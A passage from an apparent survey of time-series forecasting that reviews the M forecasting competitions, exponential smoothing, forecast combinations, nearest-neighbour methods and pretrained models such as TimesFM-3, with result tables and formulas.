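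Search time depends largely on the choice of distance. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *TS-RAG* is a different system from Ning's of the same name, measured 14.27 seconds for a search with time warping, 0.004 seconds with a learned distance and 0.002 seconds with the Euclidean distance. The learned distance also gave the most accurate forecasts. One neighbour worked better than two or four in this system, perhaps because a network that already makes its own forecast gains less from averaging out the neighbours' noise and more easily gets conflicting signals from them. In Uhse's tests, by contrast, accuracy still improved slightly between ten and twenty neighbours.

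Storage can be a larger burden than time. GNA takes 19 to 25 milliseconds to find the neighbours for one forecast, and the searchable index occupies less than half a gigabyte on the four datasets that Uhse timed. But the file of prepared neighbours for training grows with the number of windows, series and neighbours. It reached 36 gigabytes for a set of electricity customers and 106 gigabytes for the largest traffic network.

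## Exponential smoothing in the forecasting competitions

Researchers who propose a forecasting method usually test it themselves, and they may know the rival methods less well than their own. In a forecasting competition, the organisers hold back the end of every series, ask entrants to forecast it, and score all the forecasts by the same measures.

In *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, Hyndman traces comparisons of forecasting methods to David Reid's 1969 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham. In 1974 Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared methods on 106 series and found that averaging the forecasts of different methods improved accuracy. When they presented this to the Royal Statistical Society, one discussant called combined forecasts "non-starters". Another, Maurice Priestley, argued that averaging could help only if the ARIMA model was inadequate,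 since otherwise its forecast alone would be optimal. That is true if the analyst has found the process that generated the data, but Hyndman thinks it absurd to assume this for real series, which come from processes more complicated than any model.

### The 1979 study and its critics

Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, tested a wider range of methods on 111 series, partly to find out why three major earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. Simple methods, including exponential smoothing, did better than ARIMA models.

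At that time, analysts fitted ARIMA models by the procedure of George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, studying each series, proposing a model, checking it and revising it. Jenkins had told the 1974 meeting that the human brain did this best. The statisticians who discussed the 1979 paper, again at the Royal Statistical Society, mostly doubted the result. W. G. Gilchrist was amazed that the ARIMA models did so badly and wondered whether Makridakis and Hibon should have estimated the first errors by forecasting backwards. Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that a properly applied Box-Jenkins procedure could do worse than so many simple methods, and suspected that the result reflected "the skill of the analyst". Priestley still held that accuracy depended on identifying the right model. Makridakis and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted his theory.

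Chatfield's objection was the most useful one, because when one team runs every method, the results also depend on its skill with each. But the objection doesn't explain why other teams had also found exponential smoothing as accurate as more complex methods. Makridakis and Hibon listed such studies in 1991, including a 1978 paper by Chatfield.

### The M competition and M2

Makridakis and Hibon answered the charge of incompetence by letting anyone submit forecasts. The M competition, whose results appeared in 1982, used 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from demography, industry and economics, each with 9 to 132 observations. Entrants could use only the history of each series. According to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, the competition covered 15 methods and nine variations. Methods that took too much work to run on all 1,001 series, such as the Box-Jenkins procedure,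 were run on a sample of 111.

The results largely confirmed the 1979 study. The organisers concluded that statistically complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones, that the ranking of methods depends on the error measure and the forecast horizon, and that averaging the forecasts of several methods is, on average, more accurate than using those methods individually.

"Not necessarily" is a weaker claim than "simple methods are better", and some simple methods did badly. In their 1991 study, Makridakis and Hibon ran three smoothing methods on all 1,001 series. The table shows each method's mean absolute percentage error with starting values from a least-squares fit.

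| Periods ahead | Simple smoothing | Holt's linear trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 21.3% | 18.5% |
| 12 | 16.9% | 21.3% | 17.2% |
| 18 | 26.1% | 33.6% | 27.4% |
| All horizons | 17.0% | 19.8% | 17.0% |

The errors of simple smoothing and the damped trend decrease between forecast horizons of 6 and 12 periods because only the monthly series have forecasts that far ahead. Across the starting values and loss functions that Makridakis and Hibon tried, the average error of Holt's method ranged from 18.7% to 30.5%, while that of the damped trend stayed between 16.7% and 17.7%.

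The *Journal of Forecasting* published a set of commentaries on the competition in 1983. Armstrong and Lusk introduced them in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, noting that the original paper contained little interpretation. Newbold objected to settling such a complex question with a single competition. MOFC, the forecasting centre that Makridakis founded, replies on its page *M1 competition* that other researchers have replicated the findings with new data and methods. Hyndman's reservation is that every series contained only positive values, which made percentage errors possible but did not represent real data well.

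A company's forecasters usually know more about a series than its past values. The M2 competition tested whether this knowledge improves accuracy, using 29 series, 23 of them from participating companies. Forecasters worked in real time, could use their own views of the economy and the industry, and could ask the companies for information. *The M2-competition* (1993) reports few or no differences in accuracy from the M competition and the 1979 study. M2 had too few series to detect a small benefit, but a large one should have been visible.

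Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) note that simple methods were more accurate than ARIMA models in all three studies. *Forecasting Accuracy and System Complexity*, a 1995 survey, reached the same conclusion and stressed the difference between fitting the past and forecasting the future.

### M3 and the tourism contest

Makridakis and Hibon called their next competition, M3, "a final attempt" to settle the question. They ran it in 1998 and reported the results in 2000. It had 3,003 series from business, finance, economics and demography, with 14 to 126 observations each. The methods included neural networks and expert systems, and Armstrong's *Should We Redesign Forecasting Competitions?* (2001) lists the inclusion of commercial programs among M3's improvements. The table shows the sMAPE of some of the methods.

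| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All 3,003 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 16.9% | 9.0% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| ForecastPro | 17.1% | 9.8% | 13.9% | 13.2% |
| Average of simple, Holt and damped smoothing | 17.1% | 9.2% | 14.5% | 13.5% |
| Damped trend | 17.2% | 9.3% | 14.6% | 13.6% |
| Automatic Box-Jenkins | 17.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| Naive2 | 17.9% | 10.0% | 16.9% | 15.5% |

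The organisers again concluded that simple methods did as well as complex ones. Hyndman points out that the two best entries, Theta and ForecastPro, did not look simple. Both involved exponential smoothing, however. Theta is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with drift, and ForecastPro, a commercial package, chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models for each series. The damped trend alone achieved about three quarters of Theta's improvement over Naive2.

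The only neural network in M3 did relatively poorly, which led to NN3, a separate contest for such methods. Years later, Hyndman tested his automatic ETS and ARIMA programs, and the average of their forecasts, on the M3 data and found all three close to the best original entries. He regretted that none of the software companies had published updated results.

In a study published in 2011, George Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and others compared forecasting methods on 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly tourism series. Methods that used only the past values of each series were more accurate than those that used explanatory variables, such as income and prices. Automatic programs, including ETS, forecast the seasonal series well, but the naive forecast was hard to beat on the yearly series.

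Athanasopoulos and Hyndman also used the data for a public contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Entrants could submit repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. Hyndman says this leads to much better results because teams keep trying to overtake each other.

### M4

M4 ran from January to May 2018 with 100,000 series and, according to MOFC's *M4 competition*, €27,000 in prizes. The organisers added weekly, daily and hourly data, asked for prediction intervals as well as point forecasts, and required competitors to post their code. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 50 of the 248 participants forecast all the series. The organisers' main benchmark, Comb, was the average of simple, Holt and damped smoothing.

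| Method | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN, the winner | 11.4% | 1.54 | 0.821 |
| Second place, a weighted combination | 11.7% | 1.55 | 0.838 |
| Theta | 12.3% | 1.70 | 0.897 |
| Comb | 12.6% | 1.66 | 0.898 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 12.7% | 1.67 | 0.903 |
| Damped trend | 12.7% | 1.68 | 0.907 |
| Automatic ETS | 12.7% | 1.68 | 0.908 |
| Holt's linear trend | 13.8% | 1.77 | 0.971 |
| Simple smoothing | 13.1% | 1.89 | 0.975 |
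| Naive2 | 13.6% | 1.91 | 1 |

The old dispute between ARIMA and exponential smoothing had almost disappeared. When a program chose the ARIMA models, the two approaches differed in accuracy by less than 1%. ARIMA models could therefore do as well as simple methods, as the Box-Jenkins side had argued, but without the skilled analyst it had thought necessary.

ES-RNN, Smyl's hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, had an sMAPE 9% lower than Comb's. This was the first clear win in the series for a complex method. Comb still achieved 57% of the winner's improvement over Naive2, using three formulas simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Of the six entries that relied on machine learning alone, none beat Comb and only one beat Naive2.

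*The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, with weights that an algorithm learned from the whole collection of series. A much simpler entry, the median of four automatic forecasts (ETS, ARIMA, Theta and a variant of exponential smoothing), came sixth with an OWA of 0.848.

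### M5

M5 took place on Kaggle from March to June 2020. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) write in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that they designed it in response to criticism of M4, whose series were mostly unrelated and came without outside information. The new data were the daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, together with prices, promotions and special events. Many of the series were intermittent. Entrants first received 1,913 days of history and forecast the next 28 days, with a leaderboard showing their progress. They then received the actual sales for those days and forecast the following 28 without feedback. This second set of forecasts decided the result.

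The 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores add up to larger ones, such as the sales of a department, a store or a state. In all there were 42,840 series on twelve levels. The organisers scored each series by the root mean squared scaled error,

$$S = \frac{(y_2-y_1)^2+(y_3-y_2)^2+\dots+(y_T-y_{T-1})^2}{T-1}, \qquad \text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{(\hat{y}_{T+1}-y_{T+1})^2+\dots+(\hat{y}_{T+H}-y_{T+H})^2}{H\,S}}$$

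which is like MASE but with squared errors. Here $S$ is the mean squared error that the naive forecast, one step ahead, would have made over the history. They weighted the series within a level by sales revenue and then averaged the twelve levels equally.

The organisers also ran 24 benchmarks. The most accurate, bottom-up exponential smoothing, scored 0.671. A program chose an ETS model for every product in every store, then added up the forecasts to forecast the larger series. The winner, a South Korean undergraduate, scored 0.520, 22.4% better. The winning entry averaged six forecasts for each series, all from LightGBM, a program that builds regression trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The student trained these models on many series together, some on all the products in a store and others on a single category or department.

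*A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) quotes the M5 organisers, who counted only two sophisticated methods in M4 that beat the simple statistical ones. In M5, all of the top 50 methods used machine learning.

Most entrants did much worse. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) reports that 5,507 teams from 101 countries entered. Of these, 48.4% beat the naive forecast, 35.8% beat the seasonal naive forecast and only 7.5%, or 415 teams, beat the smoothing benchmark. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) suggests treating 7.5% as a rough prior probability that a data-science team will outperform exponential smoothing. That is probably too pessimistic for a serious team. More than half of the entrants failed to beat a forecast that repeats the last value, so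 many entries were probably unfinished or faulty. Kolassa accepts that teams may have lost interest after a first attempt, but argues that this also shows beating exponential smoothing takes work.

### Why M5 favoured global models

M5 gave entrants information, such as prices, that simple exponential smoothing does not use. Suppose a product sells one unit a day and a two-week price cut raises this to 1.5. If daily sales vary like random counts, the average over those 14 days has a standard error of about 0.33, so this product's data alone barely show whether the price cut raised sales. A model trained on 100 similar price cuts estimates the effect with a standard error of about 0.03. Simple smoothing raises its forecast only after sales have risen, and the forecast stays too high after the price goes back up.

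Outside variables also help more when the forecaster knows their future values. A retailer sets its own prices and knows the dates of holidays, but a tourist board has to forecast next year's incomes before it can use them. M6, which ran in 2022 and 2023, asked entrants to forecast financial assets and make investment decisions.

*Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reviews six earlier contests on business data, with daily or weekly series and often with outside variables. As in M5, averages of global models tended to do better than single local models.

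The scoring also increased the measured advantage of global models. Rahul (2020), in *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony*, noted from the organisers' presentation that the improvements were larger at higher levels of aggregation. The nine levels from total sales down to the departments of each store contain 154 of the 42,840 series but made up three quarters of the score. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) reports that the winner beat the smoothing benchmark by only about 3% on individual products in individual stores.

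The lead grows with aggregation because random errors partly cancel in a total, while shared biases add up. Suppose 100 products each have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10, and a method also forecasts each product 1 unit too low. Correcting this bias reduces the typical error for one product from 10.05 to 10, or 0.5%. For the total of all 100 products, the random errors have a standard deviation of 100 and the biases add up to 100, so correcting the bias reduces the typical error from 141 to 100, or 29%. A global model that learns a shared effect, such as a holiday, may therefore barely improve the forecast for one product but greatly improve the forecast for a store.

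Kolassa found that the winner had a lower squared error than the smoothing benchmark on 58.5% of the series, while the benchmark beat all of the top five entries on 19.3%. The runner-up beat the benchmark on only 6.7%, which Kolassa attributes to the runner-up's forecasts being whole numbers. For a product that sells 0.4 units a day on average, neither 0 nor 1 is a good forecast of the mean.

A separate study, *Wielding Occam's razor*, tested exponential smoothing against LightGBM on the Walmart data. Smoothing was 0.57% more accurate than an average of LightGBM models, and 0.42% more accurate when the program considered fewer smoothing models. It also needed much less computing. The study's LightGBM setup differed from the winner's, so the result shows only that using a global method does not guarantee an advantage.

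Kolassa also doubts that Walmart represents other retailers. Walmart keeps its everyday prices low and runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier for exponential smoothing to forecast. Other retailers' promotions can vary widely in their terms and effects, and Kolassa expects methods that use promotion data to have a clearer advantage there. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* compared the statistical features of the M5 series with those of series from Corporación Favorita, a grocery retailer, and a large Greek supermarket chain, and found only minor differences. This supports applying M5's results more widely, but series with similar features can still respond differently to a promotion.

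A more accurate forecast may not change what a shop orders when products come in packs. At a European retailer that Kolassa worked with, only 168 of 929 products came in packs of one, and the most common pack size was twelve. If a shop has none of a product in stock and can order only packs of eight, forecasts of four and six units for the week lead to the same order.

Kolassa warns that leaderboards also reward risk. A team gains little by finishing 20th instead of 50th, so it may prefer unusual forecasts that have a small chance of reaching the top ten. Luck therefore helps decide the winner among thousands of teams, but Kolassa does not think it explains why gradient-boosted trees, the type of model LightGBM builds, consistently did well. Later evidence supports his view. In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026), a LightGBM model scored 0.551 on the final 28 days of M5, 18%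 better than the smoothing benchmark.

### Why combinations do well

Combinations of forecasts did well from the 1974 study to M5, where the winner averaged six forecasts. One reason is that forecasts often miss on opposite sides of the outcome. In the earlier example with a level of 100 and a trend of 2, the forecasts twelve periods ahead were 100 from simple smoothing, 124 from Holt's method and 112.9 from the damped trend. If the outcome is 110, their errors are −10, 14 and 2.9. The average of the three is 112.3, an error of 2.3.

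For any set of $n$ forecasts $f_i$ with average $\bar f$, and an outcome $y$,

$$(\bar f-y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of the members' forecasts around their mean, so it is smaller than the members' average whenever they disagree. Averaging therefore helps a forecaster who doesn't know beforehand which method will be best. The combination can still do worse than its best member, but in M4 Comb beat all three of its members. Its OWA was 0.898, compared with 0.907 for the damped trend and more than 0.97 for the other two.

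A combination can also beat its best member. The earlier result for averaging two forecasts extends to $n$ unbiased forecasts. If they all have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

When the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging two forecasts cuts the error variance by 10%, averaging three cuts it by 13%, and no number of forecasts can cut it by more than 20%. Most of the gain comes from the first few methods, and adding a different kind of method helps more than adding another version of one already included.

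A poor member can cancel the gain. If one forecast's errors have a larger standard deviation than the other's, an equal average of the two beats the better one only when the ratio of the larger to the smaller is below

$$\sqrt{\rho^2+3}-\rho$$

This limit is 1.30 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.11 for a correlation of 0.8. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* averaged LightGBM with a world model, a type of neural network, and compared the average with each model on seven sets of retail data, separately for individual items and for stores and larger groups. The average was more accurate than both models in 13 of the 14 comparisons. But on the final 28 days of M5, the world model scored 0.643, 17% worse than LightGBM, and the average scored 0.565, also worse than LightGBM alone.

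A forecaster can give the better method more weight, but has to estimate the weights from past errors. When the history is short, these estimates may reflect luck more than skill, so equal weights are often safer. The M4 runner-up could learn its weights because it had 100,000 series to learn from.

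## Nearest neighbours on competition data

Nearest-neighbour (kNN) methods have rarely been prominent among competition entries, so most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from later studies that ran them on competition series. The results conflict. kNN did worse than a naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment on more than a thousand monthly M3 series, but it matched or beat exponential smoothing in a test on two long series.

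### The NN3 contest

The organisers of NN3 wanted to know whether neural networks and similar methods had improved in the ten years since M3. Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos (2011), in *Advances in forecasting with neural networks?*, report that the contest attracted 59 submissions. Entrants received 111 anonymised monthly industry series from M3 and forecast the next 18 months. The set included short and long series, and seasonal and non-seasonal ones.

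Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, list the scores of the leading methods.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 14.9% | 1.13 |
| Best machine-learning entry | 15.2% | 1.25 |
| ForecastPro | 15.4% | 1.17 |
| Damped trend | 15.9% | 1.17 |
| Simple smoothing | 16.4% | 1.21 |
| The neural network from M3 | 16.8% | 1.21 |

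No machine-learning method beat Theta. Only one had a lower sMAPE than the damped trend, and by MASE that method was also less accurate than simple smoothing.

In 2017, Martínez and colleagues developed an automatic kNN method by comparing ways of modelling and preprocessing on the NN3 series. They judged the result "quite effective" for such a simple technique. Because they developed the method on these series, its accuracy there probably overstates how well it would do on new ones. Tajmouati, Wahbi and colleagues (2021), in *Applying k-nearest neighbors to time series forecasting*, add that the outcome may depend on the order in which the researchers settled the options. For example, if differencing helps only with short windows, an analyst who fixes a long window first will reject it.

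To handle outliers, the program replaces a value with the average of its two neighbours if the value is at least four times as large as both the median of the three values before it and the median of the three after it. In the series 10, 12, 11, 60, 12, 10, 13, these medians are 11 and 12, so the limit is 48 and the program replaces 60 with 11.5. Without this preprocessing, 60 would distort every window that contains it. The rule does not catch unusually low values, such as a month of zero sales.

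### One month ahead on 1,045 series

In *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2010), Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues tested eight machine-learning methods on the 1,045 monthly M3 series with more than 80 values. They took logarithms, removed any significant seasonal pattern and scaled each series to run from −1 to 1. They held back the last 18 months and forecast each of them one month ahead. Their kNN method used one to five lags and gave equal weight to between 2 and 20 neighbours.

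Makridakis and colleagues repeated the test on the same series in 2018 and added exponential smoothing and other statistical methods.

| Method | sMAPE, 2010 | sMAPE, 2018 | MASE, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ETS | | 7.12% | 0.47 |
| Damped trend | | 7.19% | 0.48 |
| Theta | | 7.23% | 0.48 |
| Naive2 | | 8.58% | 0.56 |
| Simple neural network | 8.57% | 8.39% | 0.55 |
| Average of all windows, weighted by distance | 10.41% | 9.49% | 0.67 |
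| Regression tree | 12.05% | 10.28% | 0.74 |
| kNN | 10.35% | 11.49% | 0.80 |

In a 2018 comparison of 18 methods by Makridakis and colleagues, kNN had the highest MASE, and its sMAPE was 61% higher than that of ETS. It took about a third as long as ETS to run. Only the two best neural networks were carried forward to forecasts up to 18 months ahead, so the comparison doesn't show how kNN performs at longer horizons.

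In the 2010 test, kNN was less accurate than the neural network largely because of series with a trend. It had an sMAPE of 17.2% on those series and 6.8% on the others, compared with 13.7% and 6.0% for the neural network. These averages imply that about a third of the series had a trend, and that these series account for about two thirds of the gap between the two methods.

The procedure for choosing $k$ could not detect this weakness because it split the past windows at random into ten parts and forecast each part from the other nine. In a rising series, a window from the middle has earlier neighbours with lower outcomes and later neighbours with higher outcomes, so their errors roughly cancel. The window at the forecast origin has only earlier neighbours, so its forecast is too low.

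Differencing raised the sMAPE of kNN from 10.35% to 16.85%, although it should have helped. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the level of many series carries useful information, for instance when unusually high values tend to fall back. That can explain only a small part of the increase. The naive forecast, which predicts no change, scored 8.58% on these series after seasonal adjustment. Even averaging just two randomly chosen past changes would raise the typical error by about 22%, to 10.5%. All eight methods scored above 15% on the differenced data, which suggests a problem in converting the forecast changes back into levels. The program may, for example, have added up successive forecast changes instead of starting each forecast from the latest actual value.

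kNN's error was also higher in the 2018 study than in the 2010 study, while the neural network's was slightly lower. One possible reason is preprocessing. Makridakis and colleagues chose a combination of a power transformation, seasonal adjustment and detrending because it gave the neural network its lowest MASE, then applied it to every machine-learning method without checking whether it suited the others.

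Another possible reason is the software. Makridakis and colleagues describe their kNN forecast as an average, but they used the R package class. Its nearest-neighbour function is meant for classification and returns the most common target among the neighbours. Sales figures seldom repeat exactly, so the function would usually find a tie, break it at random and copy a single neighbour's outcome. If that happened, the forecasts were much noisier than averages would have been. The version that weights all windows by distance did not depend on this function, and its error was lower in 2018 than in 2010.

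### Tuned neighbours on two long series

Tajmouati and colleagues obtained much better results for kNN, but on only two monthly series: retail and food sales in the United States (338 months) and cow's milk production in the United Kingdom (411 months). They found no outliers, applied a power transformation to stabilise the variance, and differenced the data. Their forecast is a weighted average of the paths that followed the $k$ nearest windows. The $j$-th nearest gets the weight

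$$w_j = \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1}{j}+\frac{1}{j+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

so three neighbours get 61%, 28% and 11%. They forecast roughly the last 30% of each series in blocks of one to ten months. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error of the version that searches every past window.

| Months in each block | Retail: kNN | Retail: ETS | Retail: Holt-Winters | Milk: kNN | Milk: ETS | Milk: Holt-Winters |
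|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.37 | failed | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 2.12 | 2.27 | 2.36 |
| 7 | 1.29 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.66 | 2.83 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 1.57 | 1.52 | 3.07 | 3.09 | 3.21 |
| Average of all ten block lengths | 1.48 | 1.46 | | 2.14 | 2.28 | 2.44 |

On retail sales, kNN and ETS were each more accurate at five of the ten block lengths. On milk production, kNN was more accurate at nine, and its average error was 6% lower than that of ETS.

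The comparison favours kNN, because the program chose the window length and $k$ that gave the lowest errors on the same months that the table covers. The ETS and Holt-Winters parameters were fitted only to the data before each block. kNN's advantage on milk production is small enough that the tuning could account for much of it.

Tuning kNN on a separate stretch of data would be fair, but it may not be the best approach. *An Ensemble for Automatic Time Series Forecasting With K-Nearest Neighbors* compares it with averaging many kNN models with different settings. On forecasting competition data, the average was more accurate than the single model that did best on a validation set.

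Tajmouati and colleagues also tried a faster version that considers only past windows a whole number of blocks before the forecast origin. With six-month blocks, every second candidate comes from the same time of year as the latest window, but with seven-month blocks this happens only once every 84 months. The time of year matters because the data still contained their seasonal pattern. The table shows the retail results.

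| Months in each block | Months between windows from the same time of year | Error, all windows | Error, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.69 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 24 | 1.65 | 1.74 |
| 9 | 36 | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 60 | 1.64 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 60 | 1.51 | 2.02 |
| 7 | 84 | 1.29 | 2.37 |

The faster version lost more accuracy when the history contained fewer windows from the right time of year. With seven-month blocks, there were only two or three such windows, and its error was 84% higher than the full search's. The pattern was weaker for milk production, where the faster version was slightly more accurate than the full search at blocks of six, eight and ten months.

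### Short histories

Few competition series are as long as these two. Kang and colleagues, whose own method takes neighbours from other series, also tested searching for neighbours within each series. They used the tsfknn package to forecast their 3,830 series from the M competition and M3, looking 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months ahead. They described the accuracy as "very poor" but gave no scores. They left the method out of their comparison, partly because it does not work at all on short histories.

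The number of available windows helps explain this. To forecast $h$ periods together from $d$ lags, the package needs past windows of $d$ values followed by $h$ known values, and a history of $T$ values contains $T-d-h+1$ of these. The table assumes 5 lags for yearly data, 4 for quarterly and 12 for monthly.

| Frequency | Lower-quartile history | Windows | Median history | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
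| Yearly | 14 | 4 | 17.5 | 7 or 8 |
| Quarterly | 36 | 25 | 44 | 33 |
| Monthly | 54 | 25 | 108 | 79 |

The shortest yearly and quarterly series have no usable windows. A yearly series with 14 values has only four, too few for the 5 and 7 neighbours that tsfknn uses by default. A monthly series with 54 values has 25 windows, but only two start in the same month as the latest window. Most of the neighbours must come from the wrong time of year, unless the forecaster removes the seasonal pattern first.

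Trend probably reduced accuracy further, because the package's 2019 paper describes averaging past values unchanged, without the additive transformation that later became the default. Kang and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence of how a kNN method with seasonal adjustment and the additive transformation would perform on the longer monthly series.

### Which series the researchers chose

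Makridakis and colleagues complain that many papers proposing machine-learning methods test them on only one or a few series, over short horizons and without comparing them with established methods. They began their own study after reading a paper that reported very accurate forecasts of share prices, which are close to random walks. They wrote to its authors and the journal's editor but could not get the information needed to repeat the work.

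The 2010 results show how misleading a small test can be. Ahmed and colleagues' kNN method ranked fifth of eight by average error, yet it was the most accurate on 7.3% of the series, or about 76 of the 1,045. A test on only two of those 76 would have made kNN look the best. Testing more months of the same series might not correct this, because a method's advantage on a series tends to last. The difference between the errors of kNN and the neural network in one month had a correlation of 0.45 with the difference in the next. The good result on milk production may therefore be real for that series but weak evidence of how kNN performs on others.

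Testing on more series does not solve the problem if the researchers choose the series themselves. *SPINEX-TimeSeries* (Naser and Naser, 2024) compares the researchers' own similarity-based program with 18 other algorithms on 49 simulated and real datasets and reports that it consistently ranked among the five most accurate. But the researchers chose the datasets, and the simulated ones may contain clearer repeating patterns than sales data do. The program also switches to a forecast built from a fitted trend and a seasonal pattern when it finds no usable match, so its ranking does not measure the accuracy of nearest neighbours alone.

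## Comparison with pretrained neural networks

Unlike exponential smoothing, the pretrained forecasting models introduced earlier finish training before the user supplies any data. Their developers release them with fixed weights, and the user passes in the history of a new series to get a forecast.

TimesFM-3, which Google Research released on 31 August 2026, has about 330 million weights. Google trained it on more than a trillion values, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series. Ebrahim and colleagues describe how it handles a new series:

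1. The program rescales the values and removes a straight line from strongly trending series.
2. It cuts the history into blocks of 32 values and turns each block into a list of numbers.
3. Twenty network layers update these lists, combining each block with the blocks before it.
4. The network outputs the whole horizon at once, in blocks of 64 periods, with nine percentiles for each period, from the 10th to the 90th. The median is the point forecast.

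Two years of monthly data fill only three quarters of one block. The network receives no calendar information, so it has to detect any yearly cycle from the values alone.

Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, explain that Amazon's original Chronos model rounds each rescaled value to one of about 4,096 levels and treats the series like a text written in that many words. It then generates the forecast one value at a time, whereas the later Chronos-Bolt forecasts several periods at once.

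Most comparisons with pretrained neural networks concern exponential smoothing. The main evidence on nearest-neighbour methods is the test described earlier, where they came within 2% of MOMENT at long horizons.

### Nine simulated processes

Ebrahim and colleagues simulated their test series, so no model could have trained on them. They generated 200 series for each combination of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), or 7,200 in all. The forecast horizon was twelve periods. Four processes were ARIMA models, one was the additive Holt-Winters model, and one was an ARIMA model whose volatility changes over time. The other three, which no ARIMA or ETS model describes, were a sudden shift in level, growth that levels off, and intermittent demand. The classical methods selected their models automatically and were given the length of the seasonal cycle, while TimesFM-3 received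 only the values.

For each of the 36 combinations, Ebrahim and colleagues divided every method's mean MASE by that of the best method.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Where the worst occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 values |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 values |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 values |
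| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 values |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 values |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | Growth that levels off, 48 values |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest mean error in 16 combinations, ARIMA in ten, and ETS and Theta in two each.

ETS even forecast poorly on series that an ETS model had generated. With 24 monthly values from the additive Holt-Winters model, its MASE was 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. The program did not select a seasonal model for any of the 200 series, probably because of the AICc penalty. With 24 values, the penalty is 90 for an additive seasonal model without trend, which has fifteen estimated quantities, and 7.2 for simple smoothing. The seasonal model would have to reduce the sum of squared errors by a factor of about 31 to be selected. With 48 values, ETS selected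 a seasonal model every time and had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 (0.74 against 0.82). A forecaster with only two years of data should therefore use the seasonal naive forecast, or seasonal indices from a product group, instead of leaving the choice to the program.

Theta, by contrast, became less accurate with more history on the seasonal ARIMA series. Its MASE rose from 1.94 with 48 values to 4.16 with 200. It estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history, and the pattern in these series drifts.

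Software caused another failure. On seasonal ARIMA series of 96 values, ETS had a MASE of 2.41 in the Python library that Ebrahim and colleagues used and 1.04 in the standard R package. The Python optimiser had set the seasonal parameter close to zero.

ETS intervals were also much too wide after a shift in level, because the jump inflates the error variance that the model applies to every period. The classical methods' 80% intervals contained at least 97% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's contained 83% to 89% and were about half as wide.

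The low worst-case ratio of TimesFM-3 depends partly on the method it is compared with. At 24 values, the best method on the seasonal series was the seasonal naive forecast, which was given the cycle. In another simulation, with randomly drawn parameters, Ebrahim and colleagues made the classical methods test for seasonality first. The worst ratio was then 1.58 for ARIMA and 1.55 for TimesFM-3. ARIMA's forecasts had not improved, but the seasonal naive forecast had become worse. Four other pretrained models had higher worst ratios, from 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 to 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt.

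TimesFM-3 was less reliable at longer horizons. Ebrahim and colleagues extended the horizon to 48 periods and included series of 200 values that had already levelled off near 200. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last period. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.35 for ETS and 1.11 for the naive forecast.

### Intermittent, competition and economic series

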